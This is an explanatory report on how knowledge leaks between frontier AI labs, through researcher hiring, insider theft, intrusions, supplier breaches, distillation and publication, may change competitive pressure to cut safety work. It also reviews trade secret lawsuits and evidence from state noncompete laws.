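# How knowledge leaks between AI labs affect the pressure to cut corners on safety

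## Leaks, leads and safety pressure

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They keep much of their research private, but a fair amount of it still reaches competitors. Researchers change employers, friends at rival firms talk, hackers copy files, and competitors can learn a good deal by asking a publicly sold model millions of questions. Knowledge leakage means that a rival obtains a lab's private knowledge without the lab's agreement, whether legally or not. Publishing a paper doesn't count as leakage, even though rivals benefit from it.

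Leakage matters for safety because the labs are racing. Safety pressure is the competitive incentive to move faster by putting less time or fewer resources into safety, as when a lab cuts two months of testing to two weeks because a rival is about to release. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that careful development takes more time and money than careless development, and that a company loses the most by being careful when being first is most valuable. Each lab may then put less into safety than it would if it could count on the others to be careful too. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. The signers acknowledged that "intense competitive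 pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### The puzzle

Leaks narrow the gap between the leading lab and the runner-up, so they ought to make the leader hurry. An extra month of testing that wouldn't have threatened a comfortable lead might now lose the lab first place. Askell and colleagues make the point in a footnote about research races that have no finish line, where they say that the larger the front-runner's lead, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed.

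The same paper also gives reason to think that leaks reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. A company benefits from being first partly because it can keep its innovations secret and partly because latecomers cannot catch up quickly. Leaks weaken both advantages, so a lab that expects its next discovery to reach competitors within weeks has less to gain from rushing towards it. Askell and colleagues expect less of a race to the bottom on safety where the first-mover advantage is weak, but they do not predict how strong that advantage will be in AI.

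The two arguments conflict partly because they concern leaks at different times. The first is about a leak that has already narrowed the gap. The second is about leaks that a lab expects in the future, which lower the value of whatever it is racing to find. A leader can face both at once, and the arguments alone don't establish which effect is larger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an extreme case in which all labs immediately publish their capability findings, and as a result slow to the pace they would keep under coordination. Real releases come late and leave things out, and one secret reaching one rival is far from full publication.

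The trailing lab also faces pressure to cut corners on safety, perhaps more than the leader does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to unsafe choices in a game where paired players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A leak might therefore ease the pressure on the trailing lab while adding to the pressure on the leader.

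### A leader six months ahead

Suppose a leading lab is six months ahead of its nearest follower, partly because it privately developed a training method that gets more capability from the same number of chips. The follower hires one of the researchers who developed the method, but the researcher takes no files.

"Six months ahead" could mean two things. The raw lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the follower's best model in July matches what the leader had in January, the raw lead is six months. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped. That could be four months, because the follower knows the goal is reachable and can copy whatever the leader has published, or nine months, because the follower has fewer chips.

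Hiring the researcher shortens the catch-up time immediately, but the raw lead is still six months on the researcher's first day because the follower's models haven't improved yet. The raw lead shrinks later if the follower uses the method to train a better model before the leader has improved its own by as much.

In economics, a spillover is the benefit that one firm gets from another's research without paying for it. The follower's gain from the method is a spillover, and so is every lab's gain from the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017. When the follower gets the method, the leader loses appropriability, which is the share of the gains from its own research that a firm can keep. If the method would earn the leader $100 million as a secret but earns it $40 million once the follower also has it, appropriability is 40 percent.

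How much either lab should care about gaining or losing a lead depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small advantage in capability raises the chance of winning the race. Suppose two labs start level. If a one-month lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 50 percent to 90, a leak that wipes out that lead is a disaster for the lab. If the lead raises the chance only to 52 percent, hardly any lab should cut a safety test short to gain it. Askell and colleagues also point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no endpoint at which a lab has won.

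### Four things that can leak

The method in the example is the kind of know-how that *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, calls an algorithmic insight. The term covers techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, as well as tricks for running finished models efficiently. The study reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

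Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who directs a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, told the US Senate that an insight of this kind may be a single sentence, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one employer to the next. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

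A lab that receives an insight still needs the chips, data and engineers to act on it, but it can use the insight repeatedly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the technique before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on, though the technique alone would not have given it a new model to run.

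A lab's advantage from a discovery may last weeks or years, depending partly on how soon someone else finds the same thing. Sometimes another lab has already found it. Buck and Anders say in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of its training data. Leaking them to either lab would not have changed any lab's position in the race.

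A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fill a file of perhaps several terabytes, so they are harder to steal than an idea that can be passed on in a sentence. But the thief gets the model's capability at once, without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. If the researcher in the example had taken the weights of the leader's best model, the six-month raw lead would have vanished that day. The lead might well have returned with the leader's next model, because weights reveal only some of the techniques used to produce them.

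Part of a finished model can also leak through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely distill their own models. Google, for example, makes its lighter Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. A competitor can do it without permission by buying access to a model and collecting its answers as training data, as Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of doing. Toner says this lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its work but cannot capture a whole model.

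Information about a rival's capabilities can change what a lab believes about its place in the race, even if it doesn't help the lab build anything. Buck and Anders recount that OpenAI finished the main training phase of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. A competitor that heard about either model early would have had to revise its estimate of the gap between itself and OpenAI. Whether it then sped up or gave up would depend on what it had believed before. Such news can also convey some know-how. If a lab hears that a rival has made large gains by having a model reason at length before it answers, it learns which line of research to pursue.

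Safety methods are an exception, because a rival can learn them without narrowing the capability gap much. If the follower learns a cheaper way to test a model for dangerous behaviour, caution becomes less expensive for it. Outsiders know little about safety work. Buck and Anders rank it as the most important area in which lab employees are much better informed than outside researchers, ahead of model capabilities and algorithms. In particular, they say the details of character training, which shapes how a model behaves, are almost entirely private at the frontier labs.

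A lab has less reason to fund safety research if its rivals can copy the results for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) names these spillovers as one likely cause of too little exploratory safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs do such research together.

Safety methods and know-how overlap, however. RLHF made models better behaved and also far more useful, so a researcher who brought it to a new employer would have brought both improvements. One new hire may leak every kind of information described above except the weights.

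### What a departing researcher may take

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) treats information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others neither know it nor can readily find it out by proper means. The leader's method would probably qualify if the leader restricted access to it. A rival breaks the law if it acquires the secret through theft, bribery or espionage, or uses it knowing that it came from someone with a duty to keep it confidential, but it may lawfully work the method out independently or reverse-engineer it. A researcher who took no files could still have passed on a trade secret. Under *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but the skills,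 talents and abilities they develop on the job are not.

The leader cannot easily stop an employee from moving to a rival. A noncompete is a contract term that bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving, such as a year. California, where most of the leading American labs have their headquarters, does not enforce noncompetes against employees. *Section 16600* (2024) of the California Business and Professions Code voids them, and a companion section, *Noncompete contract clauses unenforceable*, applies regardless of where and when the employee signed. Under federal trade secret law, a court also cannot issue an injunction that keeps someone from taking a job, and it can put conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just because of what the person knows, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2018) explained.

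So the researcher may start the new job, but it is harder to pin down what they may share there. They may not disclose the leader's training recipe, but they may use their trained sense of which experiments will fail, and a good deal of knowledge falls between the two. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information without stopping the spread of tacit expertise and general insights. Companies do sue over the middle ground, with mixed results. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). Apple and OpenAI are now suing each other over departing staff (Shultz, *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing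 Trade Secrets*, 2026).

### From the leak to its effect on safety

Getting from the hire to its effect on safety takes several steps, and a mistake at an early one spoils the rest.

The effect of a leak depends on what leaves the lab and how. A departing researcher may know the whole method or only the part their own team built, and may also know how good the leading lab's unreleased model is. The leading lab will know about a resignation but may not notice a quiet intrusion.

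A leak helps the follower by shortening the time it needs to catch up. How much time it saves depends on whether the follower has the chips and staff to use the leaked method, and on whether it was about to find the method anyway. Other industries have dealt with poached engineers and stolen designs for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what to expect.

How the two labs respond to a leak depends on the size of the remaining gap, how decisive the race is, and how much of its next discovery the leader expects to keep. Their beliefs matter as much as the facts, because a leak cannot make the leader hurry if the leader does not know about it, at least until the follower's next model turns out surprisingly good.

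The leading lab may decide to lock down its knowledge, which is burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means limiting each employee to the information their own work requires. Their strictest levels of protection also restrict researchers' travel and communication. A lab that stops its staff from discussing training methods may inadvertently stop them from discussing safety methods too.

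## Tracing what left a lab and by what route

A leak brings a rival closer only if something leaves the lab and the rival receives and uses it. The public record shows that people and firms have taken or extracted a good deal from AI companies since 2022. There is much weaker evidence that anyone used the material, and hardly any that a competing lab's models improved as a result.

### Hiring

Researchers often move between the leading labs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists some of the better-known moves. In 2025 the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left for Meta. In a single month of 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Lilian Weng then became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within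 a year, reportedly to rejoin OpenAI. Meta spent heavily on recruits, but several soon left, some for OpenAI.

These are anecdotes about famous people, and they don't show how often people move between labs. The available counts come from lawsuits, and each covers only one pair of companies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, counted eight engineers and executives who left it for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. OpenAI says 400 people have joined it from Apple, but Apple is mainly a device maker, and the figure doesn't separate AI researchers from everyone else.

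A new hire can bring methods, memories of failed experiments and a fair idea of what the old employer plans to release, but cannot bring model weights, a large body of code or a training dataset without copying files. One person also cannot bring a team. Axios notes that research programmes depend on institutional knowledge and long-standing working relationships, and that departures interrupt projects. A move can therefore narrow the gap between two labs even if no secrets leak, because the old employer slows down while the new one gains a good researcher, so attributing the whole change to leaked knowledge would overestimate the leak.

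The fullest public account of this route comes from the dispute between xAI and OpenAI. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, Li had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to stealing secrets about its Grok models. The next month xAI sued OpenAI. It alleged that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers, and that both had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over an encrypted messaging app.

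Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specialises in such disputes, explains why. Under federal law xAI had to show that OpenAI itself had improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret, but xAI had mostly described what its engineers did before they joined OpenAI. It did not allege that OpenAI had received any of the secrets, put them into its systems or made the job offers depend on them. Courts applying California law also reject the argument that an employee who moves to a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets.

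Li never worked at OpenAI. xAI won a temporary order barring him from a role there until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Beck Reed Riden notes that this early win hurt xAI later, since OpenAI could hardly have used Li's knowledge through a job he never started.

xAI tried again with a complaint that focused on the recruitment process. OpenAI had asked Li about his past projects, and he had given a presentation while it was recruiting him. On June 15, 2026 Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that xAI may not file it again. She wrote that asking a candidate about previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process" and doesn't by itself imply an attempt to extract secrets, as MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her. A contrary ruling, she added, could make employers liable whenever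 they ask about a candidate's past work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, on the day that OpenAI asked the court for more than $1 million in legal fees, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reported.

Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI because xAI hadn't alleged enough for it to proceed. The case ended before discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over internal documents, so the court never examined OpenAI's code or training records. The dismissal therefore doesn't establish that nothing leaked.

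Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is also largely about hiring but concerns hardware. Apple accuses OpenAI, two former Apple employees, and io Products, a device startup OpenAI bought in 2025, of using Apple's secrets to help OpenAI enter consumer electronics. According to Axios, Apple also alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from prospective hires. OpenAI and the two former employees deny the allegations.

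OpenAI countersued Apple on November 27. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) describes OpenAI's claim that Apple obtained confidential plans for a new device by rehiring a worker who had spent six months at OpenAI. In October OpenAI had said that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential hardware files to personal accounts. Apple replied that its investigation had found no OpenAI material. It calls the countersuit a distraction and says OpenAI is already under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information. The trial of Apple's claims begins in July 2027. Even a complete victory for either side would reveal little about the race to build more capable models, because the disputed secrets are about devices and their suppliers.

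### Conversation

A job interview is partly a conversation between rivals, and Lin's ruling allows much of it. A candidate who explains what they worked on and why it was hard may tell the interviewer something useful without disclosing any protected facts.

People at different labs have many other occasions to talk. Axios describes the frontier companies as a tightly connected ecosystem in which they invest in one another, buy one another's services, rent from the same cloud providers and hire from the same small pool. Friends at different labs can pass on a short insight, a warning about a dead end or news of an unreleased model. They can't pass on weights or a dataset by talking, and conversation is a poor way to convey a method that takes hundreds of small decisions to get right.

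Recorded cases are close to useless for judging how much rivals gain through conversation. Li's presentation is the closest to a documented example, but Lin found that xAI had failed to show that he disclosed any of its secrets, The Straits Times reported. Conversations are rarely recorded and listeners have no reason to report them, so we would expect about as few cases whether labs leak a great deal this way or almost nothing.

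### Theft by insiders

An employee can copy any file their account can open, which may include code, chip designs, internal documents and, in the worst case, model weights. The main example in AI that led to a conviction is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of one young Chinese company and founding another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

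The legal outcome changed several times in 2026, and accounts written early in the year are now out of date:

- In January a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.
- On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which require that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the theft counts stood.
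- On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.
- In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on a Chinese startup investor, MiraclePlus, with three of its funds. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* noted that Ding was appealing his conviction.

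Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to hand secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government", a phrase quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In June, though, the judge had written that there was overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

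It is much less clear whether Zhisuan or anyone else gained anything. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The jury could convict him of theft without deciding whether anyone gained, because the crime is taking a secret with intent to benefit someone other than its owner. The State Department went further and accused the five entities of taking part in or supporting the theft for profit, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), but it can impose such sanctions without proving in court that anyone used the documents.

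The contents of the documents also limit what a recipient could have done with them. They described Google's own AI chips, its graphics-processor systems, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Toner observes that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced chip factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The software and the graphics-processor material may have been easier to reuse, since other companies can buy those processors. None of the material was a trained model, and the Justice Department's description doesn't mention training recipes for Google's language models.

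### Intrusions and breached suppliers

Outside attackers can in principle reach the same files as insiders, including model weights. The only intrusion at a frontier lab that Toner describes happened in 2023, when an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. Staff discussions can contain algorithmic insights, along with the reasoning behind them, which finished documents tend to leave out.

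Toner relies on a *New York Times* report from July 2024, so the public learned of the theft at least six months after it happened. Toner does not identify the attacker or any rival that received the information. The account is good evidence that know-how left OpenAI, but very weak evidence that a competitor advanced, because someone who steals internal discussions might sell them, leave them unused or fail to understand them.

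Labs also share material with suppliers, and a breach at one supplier can expose several labs. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that provides training datasets to leading American labs. Toner told the Senate two weeks later that much of this data could probably help to train advanced models. A rival could use a good dataset more or less directly in its own training, whereas the attacker in the OpenAI intrusion got descriptions of how to do things.

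Training data may also reveal a lab's priorities. Toner's definition of it includes examples that labs pay people to write for the uses they care about most, and collections of judgements about which of several answers is better. A competitor who read a large batch of these could guess what the lab wanted its next model to be good at, but still wouldn't have the weights or know how the lab mixed this data with the rest of its training data.

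Toner testified about the theft of data from Mercor but gave no public evidence linking that data to a rival's model. The data might never be sold, or a buyer might already have had similar data from another vendor.

### Distillation

A company can distill a lab's model by buying access to it, without breaking into the lab. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported that Chinese firms had been distilling their models. Anthropic's report, which Toner calls the most detailed, described more than 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts. Anthropic attributed the exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and judged them to be attempts at distillation.

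A large set of a model's answers can replace training data that would be slow or expensive to write, but it does not contain the network's design or the training recipe. If a lab keeps its best model for internal use, competitors can't distill that model by buying access, so this kind of copying helps them catch up with the lab's released products but not with its unreleased model.

The evidence on distillation differs from that on every other route because the victim keeps a record of what went out. Anthropic could count the accounts and read the exchanges, but it had to infer who was behind the accounts and what they wanted, and it could not watch the training that followed. The purpose can be hard to infer because academics commonly distill commercial models for research, and the labs mostly tolerate this if the result won't compete with their products.

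Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese developers distill American models, and thinks the scale suggests they get at least some benefit. How much is unclear from public information, and Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason those developers are so close behind. The figure of sixteen million exchanges indicates how much effort the firms put in. To measure what they gained, one would also need to know which answers they kept, and how much better their models became than they would have been with data from elsewhere.

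The legal status of distillation is also unsettled. The three American companies regard it as a breach of their terms of service, which makes it a contractual matter. Toner says that using it to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The White House has gone further, accusing China of distillation on an industrial scale and promising to share intelligence with the three labs, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

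### Publication

Any attempt to trace knowledge should include publication, which isn't leakage but is a common innocent explanation for a rival's progress. A paper can give every lab a full method at once, along with results showing that it works. But researchers often leave out the practical details that make a method run well at scale.

Rivals' gains from publication are also the easiest to establish, because those who adopt a published method usually say so. The transformer is the obvious example. Distillation is another. Google researchers described an early form of it in 2015, for image and speech recognition, and the firms that Anthropic accused were using a later version on language models. Toner warns against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, and credits Chinese scientists with real innovation.

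Labs can publish some things without helping competitors much. Toner argues that the trade secrets rivals want overlap very little with the results of risk tests, the goals developers train models to pursue, and the reasons developers consider their precautions sufficient.

### Telling a leak from an independent discovery

Suppose a lab hires a researcher from a rival in March and releases a model in September that seems to use the rival's secret method. The researcher may have leaked the method, but the lab might have found it by September anyway, because labs read the same papers, buy similar chips and work on the same problems. Buck and Anders say people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. If a DeepMind researcher had moved to either lab a few months before publication, an outsider would have had good reason to suspect a leak, perhaps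 wrongly.

The September release is stronger evidence of a leak if it was unlikely without one. Suppose a lab with the leaked method would release something similar within six months 90 percent of the time, and a lab without it would do so 60 percent of the time. The release then multiplies the odds of a leak by 90/60, or 1.5, so an observer who began with a 20 percent suspicion should end at about 27 percent. If a lab without the method would do so only 2 percent of the time, the release multiplies the odds by 45, and the same observer should end at about 92 percent.

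Courts have reasoned in roughly this way about other technologies. Beck Reed Riden discuss WeRide, a self-driving car company whose former executives allegedly took its code to a new competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide publicly showed driving abilities that WeRide's expert called impossible to develop independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did and most competitors didn't, and the expert testified that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar there. In 2019 the court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. In another case, a software company's products had the same odd bugs as the code it had allegedly copied.

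Neither clue works well for frontier models. New capabilities appear every few weeks across the industry, so it is hard to argue that any one of them arrived impossibly fast. Outsiders also can't readily spot the equivalent of a copied bug or an oddly placed radar in a trained model, because even its developers can't fully explain which inputs led to which abilities. Beck Reed Riden conclude that without deep access to the accused company's systems and development history, it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a given capability.

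Similar outputs are also weak evidence. A model may sound like a competitor's because its developer distilled the competitor's model, but AI-written text is now widespread on the public web, and a developer can pick it up there without querying that model.

### What the court record leaves out

A leak reaches court only if the victim notices it, thinks it can prove it and wants the dispute in public. Copied files are the easiest to notice. xAI's suit was about source code, the Ding prosecution was about documents, and OpenAI's complaint about the employee who returned to Apple was about files in personal accounts. None of them depended on what a researcher had merely remembered. Counting court cases would therefore make file theft look like the main route and ordinary job moves look nearly harmless, even if departing researchers take a lot of knowledge with them.

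Companies can have motives for suing other than stopping a leak. OpenAI argued that xAI sued to discourage employees from joining a rival, and says Apple has set "a trap" that it can use against almost any departing worker. OpenAI is the defendant in both disputes, so it has an interest in making these claims. But lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* also describe litigation as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees, which companies use partly because AI technology has few other protections. A rise in lawsuits may therefore mean that more is leaking, or just that companies are more willing to sue.

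Some labs never sue over a leak because they don't know whom to sue, as when an unknown attacker takes internal discussions. Others may not know that anything leaked. A lab that finds its private method in a competitor's model has a reason to investigate, but if the competitor used the method to skip six months of failed experiments, the lab may see only that its rival made fast progress.

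## What noncompete rules and job moves did in other industries

Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them in their heads, and court records show little about how much. US states set their own noncompete rules and sometimes change them, so economists studying other industries can compare how often people moved, how much firms invented and how many start-ups appeared before and after a change. If a rule that keeps engineers in place also slows down other firms, engineers who move probably bring useful knowledge with them.

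### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In the 1960s and 1970s the technology firms along Route 128, the highway around Boston, rivalled those of Silicon Valley, but they fell behind in the 1980s. AnnaLee Saxenian, a political scientist, attributed this largely to culture in her book *Regional Advantage* (1994). Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs freely and firms learned from one another, while the big Boston companies kept their people and knowledge in-house. Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny* quotes Saxenian's remark that most Silicon Valley firms came to accept high turnover "as a cost of business in the region". Data General, a leading computer maker on Route 128, repeatedly sued competitors and former employees.

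*The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999) argues that the cultural difference between Massachusetts and California had a legal cause. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes, while California did not because of a nineteenth-century statute that Gilson regarded as a historical accident. Californian engineers could therefore take what they knew to a nearby competitor or start-up. Employers lost out when their engineers left, but they could also hire engineers from other companies nearby.

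This explanation rests on a comparison of two regions that differed in many other ways. The Boston firms specialised in minicomputers, a market that cheap personal computers destroyed, while Silicon Valley firms made microprocessors, which went into many kinds of products. Massachusetts courts often narrowed noncompetes, and engineers on Route 128 founded many spin-offs during the region's boom. Californian employers could sometimes restrict job moves too. In 1996 the chipmaker AMD won a court order that kept more than a dozen former employees out of certain jobs at Hyundai.

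*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households, to compare how often workers changed employers in the 20 largest metropolitan areas. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law contributed to the difference.

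However, Fallick and colleagues also found that Californians outside the computer industry changed jobs no more often than other Americans, although the same law covers them. Their explanation is that computer firms build modular products, so an engineer's skills transfer easily from one firm to the next. If that is right, a permissive law increases job-hopping only where people have a reason to switch. They warned that they had no direct evidence that the law caused the higher mobility in California's computer industry, since local culture might have caused it. Separating the two explanations requires a place where the law changed and the culture didn't, rather than a comparison of different places at one time.

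### Michigan's accident

Michigan made noncompetes enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident. State law had voided them since 1905, but when the legislature reformed the antitrust statutes that March, it repealed the old act that contained the ban. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis don't mention noncompetes. "We backed our way into it," a Michigan employment lawyer later recalled. Lawyers soon noticed the change and told their clients. In 1987 the legislature kept the change, adding only that a noncompete had to be reasonable.

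Michigan is useful to researchers because it changed its law by mistake. If employers had lobbied for the change because many of their engineers were leaving, researchers would have trouble separating the law's effect from the trend that led to it.

In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before Michigan began enforcing noncompetes, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that never enforced them. They counted a job move when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. After the change, Michigan inventors who didn't work for car companies became 19.8 percent less likely to move, relative to inventors in the other ten states.

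That figure comes from a working paper. *Non-compete Agreements*, a later review by Marx and Fleming, gives the drop as 8.1 percent, citing the version published in 2009. Both figures show a drop and come from the same accident and the same kind of data, but the size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on how one models it.

The drop was also relative, since inventors everywhere were moving more over these decades and Michigan's at first did not keep up. The effect may have faded too. One lawyer whom Marx and colleagues interviewed rated the enforceability of noncompetes in Michigan at 1 out of 10 before the repeal, 8 just after it, and between 4 and 6 once judges had tired of them. Employers also became less enthusiastic, because the rule that protected them from poaching also stopped them from hiring their competitors' employees.

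Specialists lost the most freedom to change jobs. An inventor one standard deviation more specialised than average became a further 12.4 percent less likely to move. This is because a noncompete typically bars someone from joining a list of rivals, which rules out most of the employers that need a speech recognition scientist but leaves many that would hire a general programmer.

Patents are an imperfect record of careers. They omit people who never patent and any job an inventor held between two patents, and they don't show whether someone quit or was laid off. Michigan is also just one state, dominated by one industry, although controlling for car companies made the estimated effect larger.

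Of the fields covered in this literature, speech recognition is about the closest to frontier AI. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in that field and found that a quarter of those who signed a noncompete and then changed jobs left the field, often for lower pay. None of them had been sued, but they acted on what they thought might happen, so a noncompete can work without a court enforcing it. Engineers also had little chance to bargain. In a separate survey that Marx and Fleming describe, nearly 70 percent of those asked to sign heard about the noncompete only after accepting the job.

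*Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) traced more than half a million inventors through their patents and found that Michigan's became more likely to leave for states that don't enforce noncompetes, while inventors in the comparison states became less likely to move away. The most productive and best-connected inventors were especially likely to leave. One engineer at an internet search company in New York received a verbal threat from his old employer, so his new employer moved the job to California. He said the noncompete "is the only reason I'm working in California today". A state that enforces noncompetes may therefore keep its average researchers but lose some of its best.

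### A ban for Hawaii's technology workers

In 2015, Hawaii banned noncompetes for employees of technology businesses. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues found that the ban increased job moves among these workers by 11 percent and the wages of new hires by 4 percent.

They also compared careers across states, using records that match workers to their employers. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held about 8 percent fewer jobs and earned 4.6 percent less in total than equivalent workers who started in a state that didn't enforce noncompetes. The wage results suggest that noncompetes weaken workers' bargaining position, as one would expect if rivals can't make them an offer.

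Some of the extra job moves in Hawaii may have come from people following a colleague to a new employer, because the same law also banned clauses that stop departing employees from recruiting former colleagues (Economic Innovation Group, *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms*, 2023). This matters for AI labs because a group that leaves together takes more working knowledge than one person can. Hawaii's technology sector is also small and remote, which limits the comparison.

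### Fewer moves, fewer patents

Michigan and Hawaii show that noncompetes affect who moves. It is harder to tell whether less movement also slows invention at other firms. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied this in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, using all 73 changes in state noncompete law between 1991 and 2014.

Judges made nine in ten of these changes through rulings that set a precedent. In Virginia in 2002, for example, a judge held that an employer must give a worker something more than continued employment in return for a noncompete signed after the job began. The ruling changed the rules for the whole state, but it came from a dispute between one company and one employee and had little to do with how inventive Virginia was that year. Johnson and colleagues scored each state's law on an index and compared 15 states, before and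 after their first change, with 11 states whose law never changed.

When a state made noncompetes easier to enforce by an average amount (0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1), its patenting fell by 16 to 18 percent, with patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. This is a large effect for a modest legal change, and it grew over the following ten years. The estimates varied by state, and five of the 15 showed no decline.

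Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, used their own record of the legal changes and found a 13 percent fall. They attribute most of it to established firms, whereas Johnson and colleagues found that the effect was about twice as large for start-ups as for other companies.

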